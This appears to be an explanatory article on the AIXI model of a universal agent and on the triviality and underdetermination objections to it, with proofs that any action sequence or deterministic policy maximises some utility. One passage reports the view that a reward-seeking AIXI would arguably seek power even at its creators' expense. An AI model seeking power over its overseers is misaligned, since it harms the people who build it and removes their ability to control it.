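# Triviality and underdetermination objections to AIXI

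## How AIXI learns and chooses

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The triviality objection is that the model may not exclude any behaviour if the agent's goal can be anything.

AIXI grew out of a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published in 1964. Marcus Hutter turned the predictor into an agent in 2000 and described it in full in a 2005 book. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) offered AIXI as a "gold standard" that practical programs should aim for.

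Two objections put that status in doubt. The triviality objection is that the model excludes nothing, because for any sequence of actions one can write down a goal which that sequence serves best. The underdetermination objection is that many different pairs of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell which pair an agent has by watching it. The two objections are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires the definition of AIXI.

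### Actions, percepts and histories

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached some goal.

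A history is the ordered record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, including histories that would never occur under that policy. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action.

Most textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. AIXI does not, so an environment may respond to an action the agent took a thousand steps earlier. It may also contain traps, which are situations that no later action can escape. Many of AIXI's problems arise because its hypotheses include such environments.

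One remaining idealisation is that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is running him.

### Solomonoff induction

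Without actions, AIXI's problem is to predict how a string of symbols $x$, produced by an unknown process, will continue. Solomonoff proposed using every computable hypothesis at once and giving simpler ones more weight.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a given universal Turing machine, which is a computer that can simulate any other computer if it has the right program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it.

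A hypothesis $\nu$ about the sequence is itself a program, one that assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to each possible string $x$, and so it too has a complexity $K(\nu)$. Solomonoff's mixture is the weighted sum

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

In this formula, the probability of seeing $x$ is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses assign to $x$, where each additional bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight. Equivalently, it is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with $x$ when the machine is fed coin flips instead of a program. Leike connects the formula with Ockham's razor, because it gives short programs more weight, and with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, because no hypothesis starts with weight zero.

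The class of hypotheses is a little wider than the class of computable ones. It contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. The wider class is convenient because it contains $M$ itself.

Learning is Bayes' rule. After the string $x$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ becomes

$$w(\nu\mid x)=2^{-K(\nu)}\,\frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)},$$

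so a hypothesis gains weight when it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. A hypothesis that declared the data impossible drops to zero and stays there.

Suppose some hypothesis $\nu$ predicts a binary sequence perfectly, with probability 1 throughout. Then a predictor that always predicts the bit $M$ makes more probable will make at most $K(\nu)$ mistakes on the whole infinite sequence. Since $\nu$ is one term of the sum, $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-K(\nu)}$, however long $x$ grows. At each mistake, the bit that came had a probability of at most one half, so $M(x)$ shrinks by at least half. Since $M(x)$ starts no higher than 1, this can happen at most $K(\nu)$ times. For random sources the guarantee is similar but weaker. Leike bounds the expected number of mistakes beyond those of a predictor that uses the true probabilities,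 and the bound grows only with the complexity of the source and the square root of the number of mistakes that the informed predictor makes.

### Why the choice of machine matters little for prediction

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine. A language with a built-in command for printing prime numbers makes the primes look simpler than a language without one. Yet the dependence has a limit. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ can simulate $V$, there is a program on $U$, some $c$ bits long, that translates programs for $V$. Put the translator in front of any $V$-program and the result runs on $U$, so for every object $x$

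$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$, so changing the machine can increase an object's complexity by at most the length of one translator.

Together with the bound on mistakes, this shows why prediction is safe from a badly chosen machine. Such a machine may give the true hypothesis too little weight, but only by a factor of at most $2^{c}$, which adds at most $c$ mistakes. The data keep arriving whatever the predictor predicts, and every wrong prediction reduces the influence of the bad starting weights. AIXI has no comparable protection, because its own actions determine which data it sees.

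The protection is also weaker than the word "constant" suggests, because nothing keeps $c$ small. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the theorem does not guarantee fewer than $m$ mistakes, and a perverse machine can make every program that long. A few billion extra mistakes are negligible over an infinite future, but they may include every prediction made in a human lifetime.

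### Hypotheses that stop

In an ordinary probability distribution over binary sequences, the probability of $x$ followed by 0 and the probability of $x$ followed by 1 add up to the probability of $x$. Many hypotheses in the mixture break this rule because they are programs, and a program may print four bits and then halt, or compute forever without printing a fifth. Such programs cannot be left out because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probability distributions.

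The mixture therefore keeps them, and its probabilities may add up to less than one. The technical name for such a defective distribution is a semimeasure, and the missing amount at $x$ is the semimeasure loss,

$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_{b}\nu(xb),$$

where $b$ runs over the possible next symbols. Wyeth and Hutter give a simple case: let $\nu$ assign 1 to the empty string and $2^{-n-1}$ to each binary string of length $n\ge 1$. The first bit is then 0 with probability one quarter and 1 with probability one quarter. The other half has gone. From the second bit onwards nothing more leaks away, and the hypothesis behaves like a fair coin.

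One can read the missing half literally, as a chance that the sequence ends or that the agent dies. One can also read it as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis makes no further predictions and the world may continue in any way. A third option, the usual repair, is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again. Leike and Hutter regard the defect mainly as a technical trick that makes no difference, which is right for their purposes. It does make a difference once a general utility function over histories replaces reward, because somebody then has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

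### From predictor to agent

Hutter's extension puts the actions back. The hypotheses are now environments, and the universal mixture, written $\xi$, is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ percepts and $a_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ actions. The formula gives the probability of the percepts if the agent takes those actions, averaged over all environments with the same simplicity weights as before. The double bar marks a difference in role. Actions are inputs and carry no probability of their own, so the agent learns about its environment from what its actions bring about and never from the bare fact that it chose them. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. Bayes' rule works as it did for sequences, and the weight of $\nu$ after a history $h$ is

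$$w(\nu\mid h)=2^{-K(\nu)}\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}.$$

The agent also needs a measure of success. Adding up rewards over an endless future may give infinity, so the model discounts them. A discount function assigns to each step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k\ge 0$, and the weights have a finite sum. If $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards, the value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, for an agent that is about to act at step $t$ after history $h$, is

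$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h\right].$$

This value is the weighted sum of future rewards, averaged over the futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce together after $h$, and divided by the total remaining weight, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The most common choice of weights is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the next 44 steps hold about 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so later rewards barely affect the value. A discount function that drops to zero after step $m$ describes an agent with a finite lifetime. In every case, a reward at step $k$ has the weight $\gamma_k$ no matter when the agent considers it, so the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to abandon a plan.

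After a hypothesis stops, it supplies no further rewards, so the value calculation treats the missing probability as a reward of zero. Wyeth and Hutter show how much this can matter with what they call a perilous environment, in which they allow rewards above 1. Action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Each time action 2 is taken, it ends the interaction with probability one half and otherwise yields 2. With weights $\gamma_k=2^{-k}$, always taking action 1 has value 1, while always taking action 2 has value 2/3. Without the risk of ending the interaction, always taking action 2 would have value 2.

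AIXI does not know its environment, so it evaluates policies in the mixture. Because $\xi$ is a weighted sum, the value of a policy in it is a weighted sum too:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

Each environment contributes the value that the policy would have there, in proportion to its current weight. This identity carries a good deal of the later argument, because it means that one environment with a large weight and extreme rewards can settle the comparison between policies. AIXI then takes an action

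$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\,V^{*}_{\xi}(ha),$$

where $V^{*}_{\xi}(ha)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach after the history $h$ and the action $a$. In words: for each available action, work out how well things could go from there on average, provided the agent acts as well as possible ever after, and take the action with the highest figure. If several actions tie, the definition permits any of them.

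For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter writes the whole model in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum is over every program $q$ that turns the agent's actions into exactly these percepts on the universal machine $U$, with each program weighted according to its length $\ell(q)$. The bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima in front represent planning. AIXI averages over the percepts that might come next, chooses the best reply to each, and keeps alternating these steps to the end of its lifetime. Chess programs search in much the same way, but they use the opponent's best move where AIXI uses an average.

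### A worked example

Shrink the class to two environments and the lifetime to two steps of equal weight. The agent may pull a left or a right lever, there is nothing to observe, and the reward is either 1 or 0. The first environment has complexity 2 and the second has complexity 4. (The numbers are invented for ease of calculation.)

| Environment | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
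|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| $\nu_2$ | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |

With no other environments to consider, only the ratio of the weights matters. That ratio is four to one, so the agent initially assigns probability 0.8 to $\nu_1$ and 0.2 to $\nu_2$. The left lever then gives a reward with probability 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, and the right lever with probability 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. With only one pull remaining, the agent would choose the right lever.

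With two pulls, the answer changes. The agent's expected total reward is 0.85 if it starts on the right and 0.8625 if it starts on the left, given the best second pull in each case, so AIXI pulls left. The left lever has a lower expected reward on the first pull but gives the agent more information, since a failure there rules out $\nu_2$. AIXI's definition has no separate drive to explore, so the agent explores when doing so raises its expected total reward under its own weights.

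Suppose the left lever gives a reward. The new weights are proportional to 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 for $\nu_1$ and 1/16 × 1 = 2/32 for $\nu_2$, which normalize to 1/3 and 2/3. After one reward, $\nu_2$ has more weight than $\nu_1$, even though $\nu_1$ started with more because it is simpler. On the second pull, the left lever gives a reward with probability 1/3 × 1/8 + 2/3 = 17/24, about 0.71, and the right lever with probability 1/6, so the agent pulls left again. If the first pull had given no reward, the weight of $\nu_2$ would have dropped to zero and the agent would have switched to the right lever.

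AIXI does the same with infinitely many environments and, usually, a much longer future.

### A model that no computer can run

AIXI is incomputable. Calculating $\xi$ exactly would require determining, for every program, whether it will ever produce another percept. That is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess and would eventually settle on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had. Leike later proved that AIXI's actions are not limit-computable. A program can still find, in the limit, a policy whose value falls short of the best by less than a chosen margin. Exact maximisation is harder because picking the better of two actions requires knowing whether their values differ at all, and estimates that keep improving may never decide that.

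AIXI is a theoretical reference, which Hutter describes as more a definition than an algorithm. One of its scaled-down approximations, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error without knowing the rules. But the objections concern the definition, so faster hardware would not resolve them.

Hutter also claims that the definition is complete, in that AIXI's actions follow once the sets of actions and percepts, a lifetime and "any reasonable" universal machine are fixed. This is true except when actions tie for best, but the definition does not say which machines are reasonable, and it takes the reward as given from outside.

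## Why any action sequence maximises some utility function

The triviality objection concerns a more general agent than Hutter's, one whose goal may be any utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history, and the discounted sum of rewards is one such function.

Researchers wanted this generalisation for reasons unrelated to the objection. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They want a class of agents whose goals a user can specify, and a model that covers decision theory in general, where reward has no special status.

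### Putting a utility function into AIXI

Several earlier proposals had already replaced the reward with a utility function. The agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has a utility function that gives every finite history a number between 0 and 1, and AIXI is the special case in which that number comes from rewards. Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) considered agents that learn their utility function from experience. A post titled *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* applied the utility function to the agent's actions and the program that runs the environment.

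In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the utility function $u$ gives a non-negative number to every history, including a history that breaks off because the hypothesis behind it stops. Suppose that an agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The two together determine a probability distribution $P^{\pi}_{\nu}$ over complete interactions. Some of the probability falls on infinite histories and the rest on finite ones. The probability that the interaction ends exactly at a finite history $h$ is the semimeasure loss at $h$. The value of the policy is its expected utility,

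$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P^{\pi}_{\nu}}\left[u(h)\right],$$

and AIXI with utility $u$ follows a policy

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi,u}.$$

The agent's beliefs are still the universal mixture $\xi$ with the same weights, and only the quantity it averages is new. Setting $u(h)$ to the sum of $\gamma_k r_k$ over the cycles in $h$ recovers ordinary AIXI. The earlier formula also divided by the remaining discount weight, but that does not affect which policy is best.

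This formula ranks whole policies, whereas the earlier one ranked single actions after a given history. The difference does not matter, because a policy that is best from the start is also best after any history it reaches with positive probability. Otherwise, replacing its actions after that history with better ones would raise the total.

A finite history contains only complete cycles. If the agent acts and no percept follows, the history excludes that action, so the action has no effect on the utility. This convention matters when the interaction can stop.

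### Goals with no best policy

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. If it first takes action 1 at step $t$, it receives a reward of $1-1/t$ at that step, and it receives no other reward. Rewards are not discounted, so the utility of a history is just this one reward.

| Step at which the agent first takes action 1 | Utility |
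|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| never | 0 |

An agent that plans to act at step 100 would get more utility by waiting until step 101, and every later step is likewise worse than the one after it. But an agent that waits forever gets no utility. Policies can get arbitrarily close to a utility of 1, but none reaches it.

The trouble comes from a jump at infinity. A history in which the agent waits a million steps can still end with a utility close to 1, while the history in which it waits forever has a utility of 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such jumps by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For every infinite history $\omega$ and every margin $\varepsilon>0$, there must be a number $n$ such that all histories that share their first $n$ cycles with $\omega$ have a utility within $\varepsilon$ of $u(\omega)$. This means that events far enough in the future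 can change the utility only slightly. Discounted reward satisfies the condition because the discount weights have a finite sum, so the total weight left after step $n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy always exists. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from the compactness of the space of histories, but an elementary argument also works.

Fix a margin $\varepsilon$, and call a finite history settled if all its continuations have utilities within $\varepsilon$ of one another. Then there is a number $n$ such that every history of $n$ cycles is settled. If there were not, unsettled histories would exist at every length. Since each history has only finitely many one-cycle extensions, there would then be an infinite history whose finite initial segments are all unsettled, which would violate continuity.

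So two policies that choose the same actions for the first $n$ cycles differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. Take a list of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Infinitely many of them agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many agree on the second action after each possible first percept, and so on for every later step. These shared actions make up a policy. For any $n$, infinitely many policies on the list agree with it for the first $n$ cycles, so its value equals the limit of the list's values, and it is optimal.

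In the waiting example, this argument fails at the step where it compares values. The policies of waiting until step 100 and waiting forever agree for 99 cycles, but their utilities are 0.99 and 0.

Continuity also makes the utility bounded. For some n, any two continuations of the same n-cycle history differ in utility by at most 1, and there are only finitely many n-cycle histories.

### Utilities without an upper limit

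If a utility function has no upper limit, there may be no optimal policy. Worse, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that the expected utility of every policy may be infinite or undefined, which leaves the agent with no way to compare policies.

His agent assigns positive probability to every computable environment, and its utility depends only on its percepts. The theorem applies when a program can compute a lower bound on the utility from the start of a percept sequence, the bound holds however the sequence continues, and there is no limit to how large these bounds can be. For example, suppose each percept is 0 or 1, and the utility is the number of zeros before the first 1, or 0 if no 1 ever comes. A sequence that begins 0001 has utility 3 whatever comes next, and longer runs of zeros before the first 1 give higher utilities, without limit.

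The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Adding a few bits to a program reduces its weight only modestly but can make the number it prints vastly larger. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number printed by any of the first $n$ programs, ignoring those that never print one. $B$ is not computable, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.

For each of these record numbers, there is an environment whose percepts do not depend on the agent's actions and have at least that much utility. Its program consists of the short program that prints the number and a fixed routine that finds suitable percepts. De Blanc assumes a computable lower bound on the probability of each such environment, so $B$ is at least the reciprocal of that probability infinitely often. Utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many of these environments,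 and the sum that defines expected utility cannot converge.

Experience does not help the agent here, because whatever it has perceived, some environments would have produced exactly those percepts and would go on to deliver enormous utility. Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a deterministic environment that is consistent with every percept so far.

If the utility is unbounded from above in this sense, the expected utility of any policy is either $+\infty$ or undefined. If it is unbounded from below, the expected utility is either $-\infty$ or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined.

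De Blanc considers several ways to keep expected utility from diverging. One could use a smaller class of environments or an uncomputable utility function. If the utility of a percept sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit but its expected value is finite. One could also drop the assumption that utility depends only on percepts, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about his perception of his family rather than about his family. He suggests that the simplest remedy is to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence.

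AIXI can have only some utility functions, but this restriction does not block the triviality objection, which needs only utilities between 0 and 1. The restriction might have limited AIXI's behaviour if the objection had needed unbounded or discontinuous utilities.

### A utility for any finite sequence of actions

Informal discussions may state the triviality claim without proof, treating it as obvious because the universal mixture assigns positive probability to every finite history. This is nearly enough to prove the claim for a finite sequence of actions, but a policy for an endless interaction needs a different argument. The proofs below follow directly from the definitions and are not taken from a published source. Someone who accepts the claim can still think that it misses the point of the model.

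Choose any sequence of $m$ actions, $b_1,\dots,b_m$. Define the utility of a history by

$$u_b(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } h \text{ has at least } m \text{ cycles and its first } m \text{ actions are } b_1,\dots,b_m,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The claim is that AIXI with this utility takes exactly the actions $b_1,\dots,b_m$.

Suppose the agent has matched the sequence so far and is about to act at step $k$, after a history $h$. If it takes $b_k$ and continues to match, it has some chance of a utility of 1, because the mixture contains an environment that produces the percepts in $h$ and then repeats one fixed percept forever, whatever the agent does. That environment is computable, so it has positive weight, and the agent is certain to complete all $m$ cycles in it.

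If the agent takes any other action at step $k$, its utility will be 0, because either the cycle completes and the wrong action enters the record, or the interaction ends with fewer than $m$ cycles. Taking $b_k$ has positive value, so the agent must take it. The same reasoning applies at every step from 1 to $m$, which proves the claim.

This utility also meets Wyeth and Hutter's condition. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is continuous because nothing that happens after $m$ cycles can change it.

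With two actions, left and right, and $m=3$, there are eight possible sequences:

LLL, LLR, LRL, LRR, RLL, RLR, RRL, RRR.

Each has its own utility function, and AIXI with that function must produce that sequence. Take LRR, and suppose for simplicity that the agent gives each cycle a 0.9 probability of completing, whichever action it takes. The highest values it can reach are then:

| Decision | Value after left | Value after right |
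|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Step 2, after left | 0 | 0.81 |
| Step 3, after left and right | 0 | 0.9 |

If the chosen sequence had been RLL, the two columns would swap. For longer sequences, the number of utility functions grows with the number of sequences. An agent with ten actions can produce $10^{20}$ sequences in 20 steps, and each is the only optimal behaviour for some utility function.

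The proof's only assumption about the agent's beliefs is that, after every history, they still give nonzero probability to completing the $m$ cycles. Two agents with the utility function for LRR would both go left, right, right even if they disagreed about everything they were going to observe.

A known utility limits what AIXI can do. If someone announces the utility for LRR in advance and the agent then goes right at the first step, the agent is not AIXI with that utility. The model fits every action sequence only if one may choose the utility after seeing what the agent did, or if one claims only that the agent has some utility.

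A simpler way to make any behaviour optimal is to give every history the same utility. All policies then tie, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. The utility $u_b$ is more troubling for the model because it makes only the chosen actions optimal.

### A utility for any policy

An action sequence is fixed in advance, but most agents respond to what they perceive. The next result covers every deterministic policy, even when the interaction never ends.

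The obvious candidate is a function that assigns a utility of 1 to a history if every action in it follows the policy, and 0 otherwise. One version of Dewey's paper uses this function to show that any agent can be rewritten as a utility maximiser. This works for a finite lifetime, but the function is not continuous over an endless interaction. Even after the agent has followed the policy for a million steps, the utility will be 1 if it never departs from the policy and 0 if it later departs once. The continuity condition might therefore seem to exclude utilities of this kind.

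It does not, because a gentler penalty works as well. Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy, and write $h_{<t}$ for the part of the history before step $t$. Start from 1 and subtract $2^{-t}$ for each step $t$ at which the recorded action differs from the one that $\pi$ prescribes:

$$u_\pi(h)=1-\sum_{t\,:\,a_t\neq\pi(h_{<t})}2^{-t}.$$

A policy-matching utility scores a history only by whether its actions follow a given policy. A departure from the policy lowers the utility by 1/2 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2, and 1/8 at step 3. A history that departs only at steps 1 and 3 therefore has a utility of $1-1/2-1/8=3/8$.

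The utility is bounded, since all the possible penalties add up to 1, and continuous, since the penalties after step $n$ add up to only $2^{-n}$. Wyeth and Hutter's existence result therefore applies, but here it is easy to find an optimal policy directly. An agent that follows $\pi$ never incurs a penalty, so it gets a utility of 1 in every environment, whether or not the interaction breaks off. No history has a higher utility, so $\pi$ is optimal.

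Any policy that behaves differently from $\pi$ has lower expected utility. Suppose another policy follows $\pi$ up to some history $h$ and departs from it there, at step $t$. The mixture contains an environment that produces the percepts in $h$ and then supplies a further percept. The cycle therefore completes with positive probability, in which case the departure reduces the utility by $2^{-t}$, so the expected utility is below 1.

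Another advantage of the gentler penalty is that it still gives the agent a reason to follow $\pi$ after departing from it, whereas the all-or-nothing version then gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Under $u_\pi$, the agent cannot undo earlier penalties but can still avoid later ones, so following $\pi$ is optimal after any history.

A gambler with two levers might always repeat a lever that has just failed to pay and switch away from one that has just paid. This is a poor way to collect rewards if one lever pays more often than the other, but AIXI with the matching utility would always follow this policy, however much it had learned about the levers. The proof works even if $\pi$ is ordinary AIXI's own reward-maximising policy (with ties broken by a fixed rule), so an agent that pursues reward and one that values certain actions for their own sake can behave identically.

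Requiring utility to be a discounted sum over time, as reward is, does not exclude these utilities. For an infinite history, $u_\pi$ is itself such a sum, with discount weights $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ and a value of 1 at each step where the action matches $\pi$ and 0 where it does not. In standard AIXI, the environment determines the reward as part of the percept, whereas here a formula calculates each value from the agent's own actions. The triviality proof depends on being free to choose that formula, so it does not apply to an agent whose reward is fixed as part of its percepts.

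The formula for $u_\pi$ also has to contain the policy $\pi$, so for most policies it is about as complicated as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Policies that choose at random

The proofs cover deterministic policies but not randomising ones. The value of a random choice is the average of the possible actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. If going left is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.5, a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.55, so the agent would do better to go left.

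No utility function over histories can make a randomising policy the only optimal one. The policy's expected utility is an average over the actions it randomises between, so it can equal the highest value only if each of those actions has the highest value. For example, whenever a coin toss between left and right is optimal, always going left is optimal too, and so is always going right.

A randomising policy can still be one of several optimal policies. It is optimal under a utility function that penalises only the actions it never takes. Any mixture of the other actions is also optimal under this function, so an agent that goes left 70 per cent of the time does as well as one that goes left 30 per cent of the time.

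This exception is of little help to someone who observes only a single run. However the coins land, they produce one particular sequence of actions, and that sequence is uniquely optimal for the corresponding $u_b$.

### When the interaction breaks off

So far, a history that ends early has kept the utility the formula gives it, which fits interpreting missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter also develop an interpretation of missing probability as ignorance.

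On that view, a hypothesis with missing probability stands for a whole set of ordinary probability distributions, which the literature on imprecise probability calls a credal set. Each member spreads the missing probability over the possible continuations in a different way. To calculate a value, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up as usual. In this setting it gives the lowest expected utility in the set. In effect, it assigns to a history that breaks off the utility of its worst possible infinite continuation:

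$$\underline{u}(h)=\inf_{\omega\text{ continues }h}u(\omega).$$

For ordinary AIXI, with rewards from 0 upwards, the two views agree because the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and an agent that dies also gets no further reward.

The death view and the Choquet integral can give different results when the lowest possible reward is not zero. In the perilous environment, where action 2 may end the interaction, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 under the death view, and always taking action 1 is worth 1. The rewards there are never below 1, so the Choquet integral counts a reward of 1 for every missing step. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, raising it to 4/3, so an assumption meant to be pessimistic makes the agent prefer the risky action.

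Negative rewards reverse the problem, because death prevents further losses. An agent that can receive only negative rewards may therefore try to die, a behaviour Wyeth and Hutter note from earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter. Under the Choquet integral, ending the interaction is never better than the worst continuation, so the agent has no such incentive. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and they leave open whether there is a better-founded way to redistribute the missing probability.

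The choice between these views can matter for the triviality proofs, but both give the same values for the sequence-matching utility $u_b$, so the proof that uses it still holds. If a history ends before $m$ cycles, some continuation departs from the sequence, so the worst case is 0, which is the value the history already had. After $m$ cycles the utility can no longer change.

The policy-matching utility $u_\pi$ can fail to make a pessimistic agent follow $\pi$. Suppose that the first action prescribed by $\pi$ ends the interaction with probability 0.9, and that nothing else ever ends it. If the interaction ends at once, the history is empty, and the pessimistic agent gives it the utility of its worst continuation. That continuation departs from $\pi$ at every step, so its utility is 0. Following $\pi$ is then worth only $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 1=0.1$. Departing from $\pi$ only at the first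 step loses 1/2 but avoids the risk of ending the interaction, so it is worth 0.5 and the agent chooses it instead.

This example uses a single environment, but a universal mixture can behave the same way. Some universal machines give the dangerous environment more than 5/7 of the total weight, which is enough to make departing at the first step better however the remaining environments turn out.

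A change in the formula restores the result. Let $k(h)$ be the number of cycles that the agent completes before its first recorded departure from $\pi$, and define

$$v_\pi(h)=1-2^{-k(h)},$$

with $v_\pi(h)=1$ if the history is infinite and the agent never departs. This utility rewards an unbroken run of matching actions, and a departure fixes the score at its current level. It is bounded and continuous, like $u_\pi$. The two views also agree about it. If a matching history breaks off after $k$ cycles, the worst continuation departs at the next step, which leaves the score unchanged at $1-2^{-k}$.

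The policy $\pi$ is optimal, which follows from writing the score as $1/2+1/4+\dots+2^{-k}$. A policy's value is then the sum, over all $t$, of $2^{-t}$ times the probability that it completes $t$ cycles without departing from $\pi$. Another policy faces the same probabilities as $\pi$ until it departs, and after that it can add nothing to its score. For every $t$, its probability of completing $t$ matching cycles is therefore at most that of $\pi$, so its value is at most that of $\pi$.

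The table compares the two utilities in the dangerous environment.

| First step | $u_\pi$, if breaking off is death | $u_\pi$, with the worst continuation | $v_\pi$, on either view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$, and keep following it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Depart once, then follow $\pi$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The drawback of the change is that $v_\pi$ no longer guides an agent once it departs from $\pi$, since nothing it does afterwards can alter the score. This never matters for an agent that follows $\pi$ from the start.

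Requiring that a program be able to calculate the utility does not help either. If $\pi$ is computable, a program that has read $n$ cycles of a history can calculate $u_\pi$ or $v_\pi$ to within $2^{-n}$. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a program can approximate a continuous utility from below, a program can also approximate from below the best value that any policy reaches in the mixture under the Choquet integral. Both policy-matching utilities satisfy the theorem's conditions. If breaking off is instead interpreted as death, the theorem fails for some utilities. Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample is the ordinary sum of rewards when some rewards are negative.

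## Which choices expected utility theory rules out

The triviality proofs use very little that is special to AIXI. They require an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function over histories, and some chance that the interaction continues. The objection therefore applies to expected utility theory in general, and philosophers discussed a version of it before AIXI existed. The theory rules out some choices, but only once we specify which features of the world the utility function may depend on.

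### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Expected utility theory usually starts from preferences and derives the utility function from them. The standard derivation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947.

The theorem concerns a set of outcomes and the lotteries over them. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, such as 0.6 for an apple and 0.4 for a cherry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted these probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair die. The agent has preferences between lotteries, and Abram Demski lists the four axioms that these must satisfy:

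- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when replacing M with L inside a larger lottery leaves the larger lottery at least as good.

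Continuity here concerns probabilities and has nothing to do with the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require of utility functions.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

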